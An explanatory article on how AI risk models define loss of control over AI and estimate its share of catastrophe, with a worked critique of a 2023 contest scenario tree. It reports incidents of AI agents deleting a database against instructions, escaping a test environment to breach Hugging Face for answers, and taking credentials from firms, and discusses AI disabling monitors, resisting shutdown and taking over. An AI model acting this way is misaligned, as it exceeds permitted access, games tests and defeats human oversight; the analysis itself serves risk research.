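# Loss-of-control scenarios in AI risk models and how much interventions are expected to reduce them

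## What loss of control means and what a risk model calculates

Loss of control means a situation in which humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose actions matter. It is one of several ways AI might lead to a catastrophe; another is deliberate misuse by people. To compare safety measures, analysts estimate how much of the total risk comes from each of these routes and how much of it a given measure would remove. They sort possible futures into classes, or branches, estimate the probability of catastrophe in each, and then estimate how far the measure would lower it. The results rest on judgement because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. They also depend on which futures an analyst puts in the loss-of-control branch, and definitions of the term differ a good deal.

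### Competing definitions

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research institute RAND, defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. (A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, like today's chatbots and software agents.) Under this definition, control can fail without a catastrophe following, which matters when counting cases. The RAND team also found that governments and developers lacked a common framework for these risks, and that there was no clear threshold for when an incident should set off an emergency response.

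Two other definitions carry more official weight because both came out of long consultations. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by a large international group of experts, used a stricter definition, which required AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared the two and found that they classify ordinary cases differently. A coding agent recently wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. On a literal reading of the Code, this was loss of control because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it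 did not meet the Report's definition because regaining control was easy.

The same comparison showed that the Report's wording left unclear whether a case counts if recovery is possible but extremely expensive. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), resolves this by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

Some definitions are wider still. A 2025 US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as the point at which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. It also includes a scale of warning levels. At level 1 the worrying behaviour appears only in research settings, and at level 5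 corrective measures no longer work and the harm is large.

The probability of loss of control depends heavily on how the term is defined. A forecaster who uses the Senate bill's wording should put the probability close to 100% and expect most instances to do little damage. One who uses the 2026 Report's wording will give a much lower probability, but for a much more serious event. The two could publish very different numbers even if they agreed about everything that is going to happen.

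### Degrees of severity and persistence

Stix and her co-authors at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, responded by defining degrees of loss of control instead of setting a single threshold. They read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that were described in causal detail and would count as loss of control under at least one of four governance documents. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the damage.

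They placed these 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way, including how hard it is to stop the AI system itself. They used economic damage in dollars as a proxy for both. The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion (about $1.4 billion after inflation). The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. These two boundaries separate three degrees of loss of control.

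| Degree | What it covers | Concrete scenarios (of 12) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion | 0 | An agent deletes a database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, containable at high cost | 8 | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure; recovery is slow |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | 4 | Human extinction |

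No scenario fell in the lowest class; the least costly came to about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not have everyday malfunctions in mind when they write about loss of control. In the rest of the playbook, which proposes limits on how people deploy AI systems, Stix and colleagues use the term only for the upper two degrees.

The grading is useful, but the chart behind it is weaker than it looks. The team could not price persistence separately, so each scenario has the same dollar figure on both axes and the chart shows only one dimension. The scale is also logarithmic. The $1.4 billion line sits at 62 out of 100 and extinction, priced at $550 trillion, sits at 100, which makes a factor of nearly 400,000 look modest. The team acknowledges that extinction may be over-represented among the 12 because it is so easy to price. The counts reflect what people have written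 about and are no guide to likelihood, which the playbook does not estimate.

The missing second dimension affects how one thinks about the worst cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) splits the 2026 Report's phrase in two. Where regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need plans for containing the system and removing the threat. Where it would be impossible, no response plan helps, and only prevention is useful. The paper notes that the impossible cases need not end in extinction, since humanity might survive indefinitely on the margins of a world it no longer runs. Such a future would be as persistent as extinction but kill far fewer people, a combination that a single dollar figure doesn't represent well.

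### Active and passive forms

Loss of control can also be divided into active and passive forms, a distinction that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes in its survey of the literature. In the active form, the AI system undermines human control, for example by disabling the software that monitors it. In the passive form, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps because the system's decisions are usually good and checking them is tedious.

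The active form usually presupposes misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, though a person could also instruct a system to undermine control. The passive form does not require unintended goals. Every system might do what its users ask while society loses the ability to do without them or to change course. The slow version of this is usually called gradual disempowerment, but the passive form can also be fast. Gruetzemacher's "accidental" loss of control, which overlaps heavily with the passive form, includes groups of AI agents that interact too quickly for any human to step in.

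Published judgements about loss of control differ in scope. The 2026 Safety Report confines its chapter on loss of control to the active form and covers over-reliance elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also includes gradual loss of influence and the deliberate release of highly autonomous agents. A probability estimated for the narrower definition therefore cannot be used for the broader one.

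### The state of the evidence in 2026

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They reported that experts disagree widely about its likelihood. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The Singapore agenda also described current capabilities as insufficient in August, but it cites Bengio and colleagues' Safety Report for this, so it is hardly an independent assessment. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found loss of control "not implausible" on weak evidence. It attributed the weakness to immature testing methods and explicitly declined to conclude that the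 risk is low.

Two disclosures came between the first and the last of these judgements. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models, during an internal test of hacking skill, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data and calls the episode a "warning shot". The company had also missed several earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic, another developer, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during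 security tests* (2026) describes. Those breaches dated back to April. The models had not escaped an isolated environment, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, according to ITWeb's *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*. In the most serious case a model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests damage near $1.4 billion, and people stopped the OpenAI agents, so these incidents were not catastrophes. Apollo's "Deviation" seems the right class, and the 2026 Report's definition does not apply, though a literal reading of the European Code would still count them as loss of control. Agents in the OpenAI test got around real technical barriers and attacked a real company, which is new evidence because most earlier demonstrations took place inside simulations.

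### What a risk model does

A risk model turns such evidence into numbers in three steps. First, the analyst lists possible futures so that exactly one of them will come true. The analyst then gives each future a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. Last, the analyst assigns each future an outcome, which can be a number of deaths, a sum of money, or whether the harm passes some threshold. In this literature, "catastrophe" means harm above such a threshold. Thresholds differ between studies, so a probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret without its threshold.

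A risk model can treat loss of control as an outcome or as a step that may lead to one. Barrett and colleagues record a minority view that losing control is itself a harm, whatever happens afterwards, which would make it an outcome. More commonly, researchers treat it as a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm, so the model must also include the probability that catastrophe follows once control is lost.

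For the active form, the 2026 Safety Report offers a natural way of listing the futures. It names three factors that would have to be present: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity to do so. The probability that all three hold is a joint probability. To calculate it, the analyst needs conditional probabilities, each of which is the probability of one thing given that another is already true. For two events A and B the rule is

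P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and a third event adds one more multiplication, by its probability given the first two.

Suppose, with numbers invented purely for the arithmetic, that an analyst gives a 50% probability to AI systems reaching the necessary capabilities by some date. In futures where they do, the analyst thinks it 40% likely that they have the harmful propensity. Where both hold, it is 50% likely that people deploy them somewhere they can do serious damage, and the analyst assumes that control is then lost. The full list of futures looks like this:

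| Future | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems do not reach the necessary capabilities | 1 − 0.5 | 50% |
| Capable systems, no harmful propensity | 0.5 × 0.6 | 30% |
| Capable systems with the propensity, no opportunity | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 10% |
| All three factors present: loss of control | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 10% |

It is easy to mistakenly use the overall probability of the harmful propensity instead of its probability given the capability. If the analyst also believes that weaker systems would have the propensity only 10% of the time, its overall probability is 25% (half of 40% plus half of 10%). Multiplying that by the 50% probability of the capability gives 12.5% for both together, when the correct figure is 20%. Multiplying the overall probabilities works only if the two factors are independent. Bengio and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they are, citing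 early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them.

The table also doesn't identify passive loss of control, which requires no harmful propensity. If people handed over every important decision to obedient machines, that outcome would fall in the second row without being counted as loss of control. An analyst who wants to count it has to add a separate row.

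The probability of catastrophe from loss of control is the probability of losing control multiplied by the probability that catastrophe follows. If loss of control has a 10% probability and half of those futures end in catastrophe, it contributes 10% × 50% = 5%. If all other causes together contribute another 5%, the total probability of catastrophe is 10%, and loss of control accounts for half of it.

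If a new rule on deployment lowers the probability of a dangerous opportunity from 50% to 40%, the probability of loss of control falls from 10% to 8%. That is an absolute reduction of 2 percentage points and a relative reduction of 20%. The probability of a catastrophe from loss of control also falls by 20%, from 5% to 4%. But if the other causes stay as they were, the total probability of catastrophe falls only from 10% to 9%, which is 1 percentage point, or a relative reduction of 10%. An advocate of the rule could truthfully describe it as a 20% cut, a 10% cut or a 1-point cut. The relative figure also leaves out the starting level. If the probability of loss of control had started at 0.1%, the same 20% cut would have been 0.02 percentage points.

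## How possible futures are divided into branches

An analyst who attributes half of the total risk to loss of control has to decide what belongs in the other half. Researchers have drawn up many lists of AI risks, some of which sort futures by what causes the harm, and others by who holds power afterwards or how quickly events move. The same future can therefore count as loss of control on one list but not on another.

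### Division by cause

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks and names four broad causes. Misuse occurs when a user instructs an AI system to do harm against the developer's wishes, such as a hacker using one to attack a power station. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake occurs when the system causes harm unknowingly. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

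The DeepMind team sorted risks mainly by which actor has bad intent, because hostile people and hostile machines require different defences. Loss of control is not a separate category in this scheme. Only the active form falls under misalignment. The passive form, where human oversight lapses, would mostly be structural, and the team leaves structural risks out of its strategy.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) instead sorts risks by accountability. It asks up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology, in this order: whether they were a unified group, whether they expected a major effect on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, whether they intended harm, and whether they were acting for a state. The first "no" determines the type of risk. This gives six types, from "diffusion of responsibility", where no unified group created the technology, to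 "state weaponization", where every answer is "yes".

This scheme divides loss of control among several types of harm. Suppose a misaligned system escapes from a laboratory. The harm is "bigger than expected" if the researchers thought the system was a minor prototype, "worse than expected" if they expected a large effect but no danger, and "willful indifference" if they knew of the danger and carried on for profit. This suits a legislator who wants to know whom to hold responsible, but anyone estimating the share of loss of control would have to add up cases from at least three types.

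### Division by power and by speed

Another approach divides futures by who makes the important decisions after the crisis, whether AI systems, a small group of people, a foreign government or nobody in particular. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, does roughly this in his 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He distinguishes futures in which AI systems disempower humans, a few people take over a democratic country, or authoritarian states gain the upper hand over democracies. His list also includes catastrophic misuse, which is a cause, and a catch-all he calls "hot mess". Because he sorts by cause as well as by who ends up in control, his categories overlap, as he acknowledges. For example, a coup carried out with AI is both misuse and a concentration of power.

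A list based only on power would avoid this overlap, but it would need an extra branch for disasters from which nobody gains power, such as an engineered pandemic released by a small cult.

Analysts have a practical reason to put human power grabs and AI power grabs in separate branches. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI systems plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably follows instructions is more useful to people who want to cause harm. They think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. But if both dangers are in one branch, a technique that makes AI power grabs less likely and human ones more likely could appear to have no effect.

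A third way to divide futures is by how quickly people lose control. Barrett and colleagues found that researchers distinguish decisive loss of control, an overt and quick takeover, from an accumulative form in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until some trigger. This distinction matters for planning because it affects how much time people would have to respond. The speed at which people lose control is easy to confuse with the speed of AI progress, but the two can differ. Capabilities could improve steadily for years before AI systems seized power in a week. In gradual scenarios, people lose influence slowly, but AI development need not slow down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

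### Variables that separate takeover scenarios

Most of the detailed stories in the loss-of-control branch are about takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs. These stories differ mainly in four variables.

| Variable | Alternatives | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | A sudden jump in capabilities, or steady improvement | Takeovers in a world much like today's from takeovers after AI systems are running much of the economy |
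| Number of AI systems | One (unipolar) or many (multipolar) | Seizure of power by a single dominant system from the combined effect of many |
| Type of misalignment | Outer or inner | Systems that pursue a badly chosen training target from systems that learned some other goal |
| Competitive pressure | Weak or strong | Failures a developer could have avoided alone from failures in which rivalry pushed people to deploy risky systems |

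Takeoff speed largely determines whether people get a chance to learn from smaller accidents. If AI improves steadily, they probably do, so a slow scenario needs a reason why they keep deploying dangerous systems. The usual reason is competitive pressure, so slow scenarios tend to assume more of it than fast ones.

Misalignment can be outer or inner. Suppose a city trains an AI system to reduce reported crime. In outer misalignment, the city has chosen the wrong target, and the system might pursue exactly that target by discouraging people from reporting crimes. In inner misalignment, the system might learn an unrelated goal, such as avoiding being switched off, and cooperate only while cooperation keeps it running. Inner misalignment could lead to the point of no return sooner, because such a system has no reason to keep the crime figures looking good once nobody can stop it. If a single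 system becomes overwhelmingly powerful in a few days, though, the type of misalignment probably makes little difference to how events unfold.

These variables are useful for distinguishing between takeover scenarios, but they don't cover all AI risk. They apply only when AI systems have goals people don't want, so a list built only from them leaves out cases such as a terrorist using a chatbot that follows instructions. Analysts who want to cover every catastrophe have to add branches in which the systems are aligned.

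### What a usable division requires

For exactly one of the listed futures to come true, the branches must not overlap and must together cover every possibility. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of existing classifications, reports that many of them meet one condition at the expense of the other, either placing the same risk in several categories or leaving risks out.

Overlap makes the total too large. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They describe this as a combination of misuse and misalignment and suggest using defences against both, which is sensible advice for an engineer. But suppose an analyst gives misuse a probability of 4% and loss of control 5%, and 2 percentage points of each come from joint cases like this one. Adding the two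 gives 9%. The correct total is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 4% + 5% − 2% = 7%.

Loss of control's share is then 5 out of 7 (71%) if the joint cases count as loss of control, and 3 out of 7 (43%) if they count as misuse. The naive sum gives 5 out of 9 (56%), which is wrong either way. It would also double-count the benefit of an intervention that stopped such recruitment.

Leaving out a branch makes the total too low. If an analyst lists misuse at 4% and takeover at 4% but forgets 2% for structural risks, the total is 8% instead of 10%, and takeover appears to make up half of the risk instead of 40%. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas can overlap and don't cover every risk, so it would be a mistake to add up probabilities for them.

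A catch-all branch covers any futures the other branches miss, but it can become too large to be informative. Barak guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, it will probably be through his catch-all branch, the "hot mess". If he is right, most of the risk would be in a branch with no particular mechanism, and it would be very hard to say how much of that risk any given measure would remove.

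Critch and Russell avoid both problems by borrowing from fault tree analysis, a method that safety engineers use to check that they have covered all possible failures. Each of their questions divides only the futures left over from the previous question, so every future falls into exactly one branch. They also point out that covering every future exactly once doesn't make a classification useful. Sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would be exhaustive but uninformative. A branch is useful for comparing interventions if its futures respond to the same measures.

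### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could lose its influence without any AI system trying to take it. They think economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also in large part because these institutions need human labour and cooperation. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of economic output and consumer spending around 70%. If AI systems did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what firms produce.

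Governments that taxed AI profits instead of wages would also depend less on their citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now. Replacing human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, with automated ones would remove another check on the state. Having the state support everyone who has lost a job may only move the problem elsewhere, because it gives the state economic leverage over the people who are supposed to control it. In the milder version of this scenario, people remain wealthy but no longer control what happens. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that permanent disempowerment of this kind would be an existential catastrophe.

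Some accounts treat gradual loss of control as a loss of control over civilisation and contrast it with both misuse and abrupt takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives "gradual loss of control" a separate category because it is unintentional and no single agent or event causes it. In DeepMind's scheme it would be mainly a structural risk, because each system might be doing just what its developer asked.

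Critch and Russell classify a very similar story as diffusion of responsibility. In their "production web", automated companies increasingly trade with one another because human-run firms are too slow. For years they supply people with cheap goods. Eventually they deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but by then people depend on them too heavily to shut them down easily. Other analysts count the production web as an AI takeover because, by the end, machines that pursue output for its own sake make the important decisions.

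The disagreement is mostly about whether the passive form belongs in the loss-of-control branch. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 post in which Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI systems in a way that led to extinction. This is one researcher's personal estimate, but for anyone who shares it, the choice of definition would move half of all probability into or out of the branch.

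### Coups by people who use AI

Would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. Barak worries that AI systems would not leak, resign or blow the whistle when told to go after a government's opponents. He adds that surveillance laws were written without such systems in mind, and that legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adopt AI, which may leave them unable to act as a check. He distinguishes this danger from loss of control because the AI systems do what someone wants, and the problem is who directs them.

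Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish misaligned AI from human misuse of aligned AI, and a coup of this sort counts as misuse. In Critch and Russell's scheme, the category depends on who the plotters are and whether they intend harm. The coup would be state weaponization if officials intend harm, criminal weaponization if private conspirators do, and wilful indifference if the plotters merely accept harm in order to gain power.

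DeepMind's scheme deals badly with a coup that the head of an AI company stages using the company's own systems. DeepMind defines misuse as something a user does against the developer's intent, which covers a general who turns a commercial model against the government. The company head's coup isn't misuse, because the developer intends it, and for the same reason it isn't misalignment. It also isn't a mistake, and it is hardly structural, since changing one person's behaviour would have prevented it. A risk model built on these four areas would leave out a scenario that many people find quite plausible.

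Most citizens in such a country would have lost control of their future, but under the usual definitions this is not loss of control over AI as long as the plotters can still direct and stop their systems. If the plotters later lose that ability, the case becomes mixed. A reasonable rule is to classify cases by who was in control when the outcome became irreversible. Under this rule, a secure dictatorship counts as human misuse, and a coup that ends with AI systems in charge counts as loss of control.

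### Wars and crises with several causes

Suppose two nuclear powers are in a standoff and both governments rely on AI systems for military advice. One system recommends striking first, the leaders agree, and the war kills hundreds of millions. If the system misjudged the other side, the cause would ordinarily be called a mistake, though Shah and colleagues reserve that term for outputs that cause harm directly, and here humans made the decision to strike. If the system knowingly misled its users, the cause is misalignment. If both governments cut their deliberations short because each feared the other would move faster, the cause looks structural. A 2023 scenario tree counts AI-assisted nuclear war as loss of control only if a misaligned system helped bring it about.

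The classification also depends on how the leaders behaved. If they had time to examine the advice and could have overruled it, they made a terrible decision but were still in control. If they had been approving the system's recommendations unread for years, the case counts as passive loss of control, even though a human gave the order. Real cases would often fall between the two, and the records needed to tell them apart might not survive the war.

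Barak's "hot mess" is harder still. In his illustration, people blame AI for job losses and public opinion turns against it. Data centre construction slows, so computing power becomes scarce and goes to the richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government restricts new models to the laboratories and national security, but some of these models act in the outside world without authority. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. Misuse, misalignment, inequality and great-power rivalry all contribute. Barak compares it to the First World War, which no participant intended to become a four-year global conflict.

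Barak puts this future in his catch-all category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* defines gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe, and Barak's story fits that description well. The future he treats as the alternative to loss of control could therefore be a central example of it on another list.

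### Rules for assigning mixed cases

One way to settle such cases is to classify each catastrophe by its final step, so that a nuclear war always counts as a war. This is easy to apply but hides the role of AI systems, since a misaligned system that wanted to kill people would presumably have to use some weapon. Another way is to ask whether the catastrophe would still have happened if people had kept control of their AI systems. This accounts for the role of AI, but the same kind of test can assign one catastrophe to several branches. For example, the war would not have happened without the misleading advice, or without the rivalry between the two states. If an analyst credits each cause with every catastrophe it was necessary for, the shares will add up to more than 100%.

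The cleanest solution is probably to fix the order of the questions, as Critch and Russell do. The loss-of-control share is largest if the analyst first asks whether people lost control of an AI system and takes out every future where the answer is yes, and smallest if that question comes last. Publishing both figures would show how much the share depends on futures that also fit another branch.

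In an example with invented numbers, the total probability of catastrophe is 10%, and the only disputed case is a war that leaders start on the advice of a misaligned AI system.

| Future ending in catastrophe | Probability | Branch if the final step decides | Branch if loss of control comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct takeover by misaligned AI systems | 3% | Loss of control | Loss of control |
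| Deliberate misuse by people | 3% | Misuse | Misuse |
| War on the advice of a misaligned system | 2% | War | Loss of control |
| All other AI catastrophes | 2% | Other | Other |
| **Total** | **10%** | **Loss of control: 3%, a share of 30%** | **Loss of control: 5%, a share of 50%** |

The two analysts agree about every event and every probability, yet one reports that loss of control makes up 30% of the risk and the other 50%. This difference can also affect estimates of what an intervention achieves. Suppose a new security measure prevents half of all direct takeovers but does nothing about bad military advice. It lowers total risk by 1.5 percentage points under either scheme. Someone who read that it "halves loss of control" and applied this to the broader branch would estimate a reduction of 2.5 points, two-thirds more than the actual figure.

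## A scenario tree worked through with its numbers

Open Philanthropy (2023), a large grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, held an essay contest on AI risk. One of its two questions was how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), if someone develops AGI by 2070. The judges' probabilities of existential catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry from May 2023, gave an answer of about 6% and estimated the probability of existential catastrophe from all AGI-related causes at about 12%.

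The entry is a good model to examine in detail because the entrants published nearly every intermediate number, including some that turn out to be wrong. Its forecasts are three years old, and it did not win any of the contest's six prizes, which drew 135 submissions (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

The entrants used a scenario tree, a diagram that splits possible futures step by step and gives each branch a probability. Joseph Carlsmith's earlier model multiplied the probabilities of the conditions for a single route to disaster. The entrants wanted one model to cover every AGI-related catastrophe, so that raising one branch's share would mean lowering another's. They defined AGI as AI that can do all economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, profitably and after less than a year of adapting workflows.

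### The starting figure of 26%

The entrants began with two forecasts from Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions from the public. The first, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), covers a fall of that size within any five-year period and stood at 38% in May 2023. The second, from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, was a 46% chance that such a catastrophe, if it happens, will be due to an AI failure. Multiplying the two gives a 17% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

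Neither forecast assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, as the contest question does. The entrants therefore divided by 65%, their figure for the probability that it does:

38% × 46% ÷ 65% ≈ 17% ÷ 65% ≈ 26%.

Dividing 17% by 65% gives the probability of catastrophe conditional on AGI by 2070 only if every AI catastrophe before 2100 happens in a future where AGI arrives by 2070. But without AGI by 2070, a catastrophe could still come from a weaker system or from an AGI that arrives in 2080. Suppose the risk in futures without AGI by 2070 is 5%. Those futures make up 35% of the total, so they account for 1.75 points of the 17, and the result falls from about 26% to 15.25% ÷ 65%, or about 23%.

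The entrants took the 65% from work by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, where it was a lower bound ("more than 65%") for "transformative AI", a related but different concept. Using it here also mixes two sets of beliefs. The 17% came from Metaculus forecasters, so it should be divided by the probability of AGI those forecasters had in mind. If they thought AGI by 2070 was 90% likely, the starting figure would be 19%. As a forecast, though, 65% still looks reasonable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, most experts expected AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050.

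### Four splits and sixteen leaves

The tree starts from the assumption that an AGI catastrophe has happened and asks four questions about the world in which it happened.

The first question is whether competition was intense, meaning that AI companies or states had followed a "win at all costs" strategy for more than a year. The entrants gave this a 60% probability. They cited the short leads of record-setting models (a median of about 0.6 to 0.7 years) and US restrictions on chip exports to China, but said they were very uncertain about the companies.

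The second question is takeoff speed, which here means roughly how quickly the leading system goes from AGI to a dominance that nobody could defeat. The third is whether there will be one dominant AI system or several. There will be several if a rival reaches AGI before the leader becomes dominant, and one otherwise. The last question is whether the AI is misaligned.

Each path through the four questions ends in a "leaf", and the leaf's probability is the product of the probabilities along the path. Take intense competition (60%), a fast takeoff given intense competition (50%), a single system given both (60%) and misalignment given all three (70%):

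0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126.

This leaf therefore holds 12.6% of AGI catastrophes. The published splits give the following probabilities for all sixteen.

| Competition | Takeoff | AI systems | Misaligned leaf | Aligned leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense | Fast | One | 12.6% | 5.4% |
| Intense | Fast | Many | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Intense | Slow | One | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Intense | Slow | Many | 13.65% | 7.35% |
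| Mild | Fast | One | 5.85% | 3.15% |
| Mild | Fast | Many | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Mild | Slow | One | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Mild | Slow | Many | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| **Total** | | | **63.9%** | **36.1%** |

The essay's summary of the tree mistakenly gives fast takeoff 40% and a single dominant system 54%, which are the simple averages of the splits. Weighting each split by the probability of reaching it gives 42% and 50%, so the entrants are wrong to say that their tree favours a single system. The later steps use the leaf probabilities, so the mistake shouldn't affect the final result.

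A bigger problem is that the splits are supposed to describe worlds in which a catastrophe has occurred, but the reasons for them describe the world in general. The entrants argue, for example, that a fast takeoff leaves less time to align an AGI. That is a reason to expect misaligned AGI, whether or not a disaster follows. If misaligned systems are more likely to cause catastrophes, they should be more common among catastrophes than among AGI futures as a whole. Suppose that 64% of all AGI futures have misaligned systems and that catastrophe is three times as likely in those futures. Misaligned systems would then be present in

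(0.64 × 3) ÷ (0.64 × 3 + 0.36) = 84%

of catastrophes. The loss-of-control share would probably rise too, since the entrants assign more loss of control to misaligned leaves.

The first split, on which they spent the most effort, has surprisingly little effect on the misaligned total. Raising the probability of intense competition from 60% to 90%, with the later splits unchanged, increases that total only from 64% to 68%.

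### From leaves to existential catastrophes

For each leaf, the entrants then judged what fraction of catastrophes would involve loss of control. Their figures range from 1%, for a single aligned system after a slow takeoff under mild competition, to 70%, for many misaligned systems after a fast takeoff under intense competition. Loss of control here includes deliberate power-seeking by AI systems, Critch's "production web" and accidental escalation by automated military systems. The other catastrophes are mostly harm that people do with AI systems they control, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and stable totalitarian rule.

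The simple average of the sixteen fractions is 29%. Weighting them by the probabilities of the leaves raises the average to 35%, which is the estimated share of AGI catastrophes due to loss of control. The estimates for competition, takeoff and the other factors therefore add only six percentage points. The other 29 points come from sixteen direct judgements about loss of control, for which the essay gives only general reasons.

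The last step separates recoverable catastrophes from unrecoverable ones, which the entrants treat as existential. A catastrophe is unrecoverable if humanity goes extinct or no surviving group is large enough to sustain a population. A dystopia also counts if humanity has less than a 50% chance of returning to its earlier level within 1,000 years. The probability that a catastrophe is unrecoverable is as high as 80% for loss of control and between 20% and 55% for the other category. The entrants set the lower limit at 20% because they think pandemics and nuclear wars made worse by AI could be devastating, and the upper limit at 55% because people who still control an AI system can probably limit the damage.

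The leaf with the 70% fraction holds 9.6% of AGI catastrophes, so loss of control in this leaf makes up 9.6% × 70% = 6.7% of them. The entrants assumed that catastrophes are harder to recover from with more competition, speed, rival systems and misalignment, so the 80% maximum must apply to this leaf. That gives 6.7% × 80% = 5.4% of AGI catastrophes, and multiplying by the starting 26% gives 1.4%. This one leaf out of sixteen therefore supplies about a quarter of the final figure for loss of control.

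Adding up all the leaves gives the final table, where every probability is conditional on AGI by 2070. Small discrepancies in the totals are due to rounding.

| Outcome | Loss of control | Other AGI catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| **Total** | **9.1%** | **16.9%** | **26.0%** |

Loss of control makes up 35% of catastrophes (9.1 ÷ 26.0) but 49% of existential catastrophes (5.7 ÷ 11.7). The share rises because catastrophes from loss of control are harder to recover from. About 63% of them are existential (5.7 ÷ 9.1), compared with 36% of the others (6.0 ÷ 16.9).

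The two shares are easy to confuse. Loss of control causes 35% of all AGI catastrophes but 49% of existential ones. Applying the 35% to the 11.7% total for existential catastrophes gives 4.1% instead of 5.7%, which would undervalue any measure against loss of control by more than a quarter. Applying the 49% to all disasters that kill a tenth of humanity would overvalue such measures.

### A joint probability with a conditional label

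The essay reports "p(existential catastrophe | LoC)", the probability of existential catastrophe given loss of control (LoC), first as 22% and later as 5.7%. But both are joint probabilities. The 22% is the fraction of all AGI catastrophes that both involve loss of control and are unrecoverable. The 5.7% is the probability, given AGI by 2070, of an unrecoverable catastrophe involving loss of control. In the entrants' own table, the probability given loss of control is 63%.

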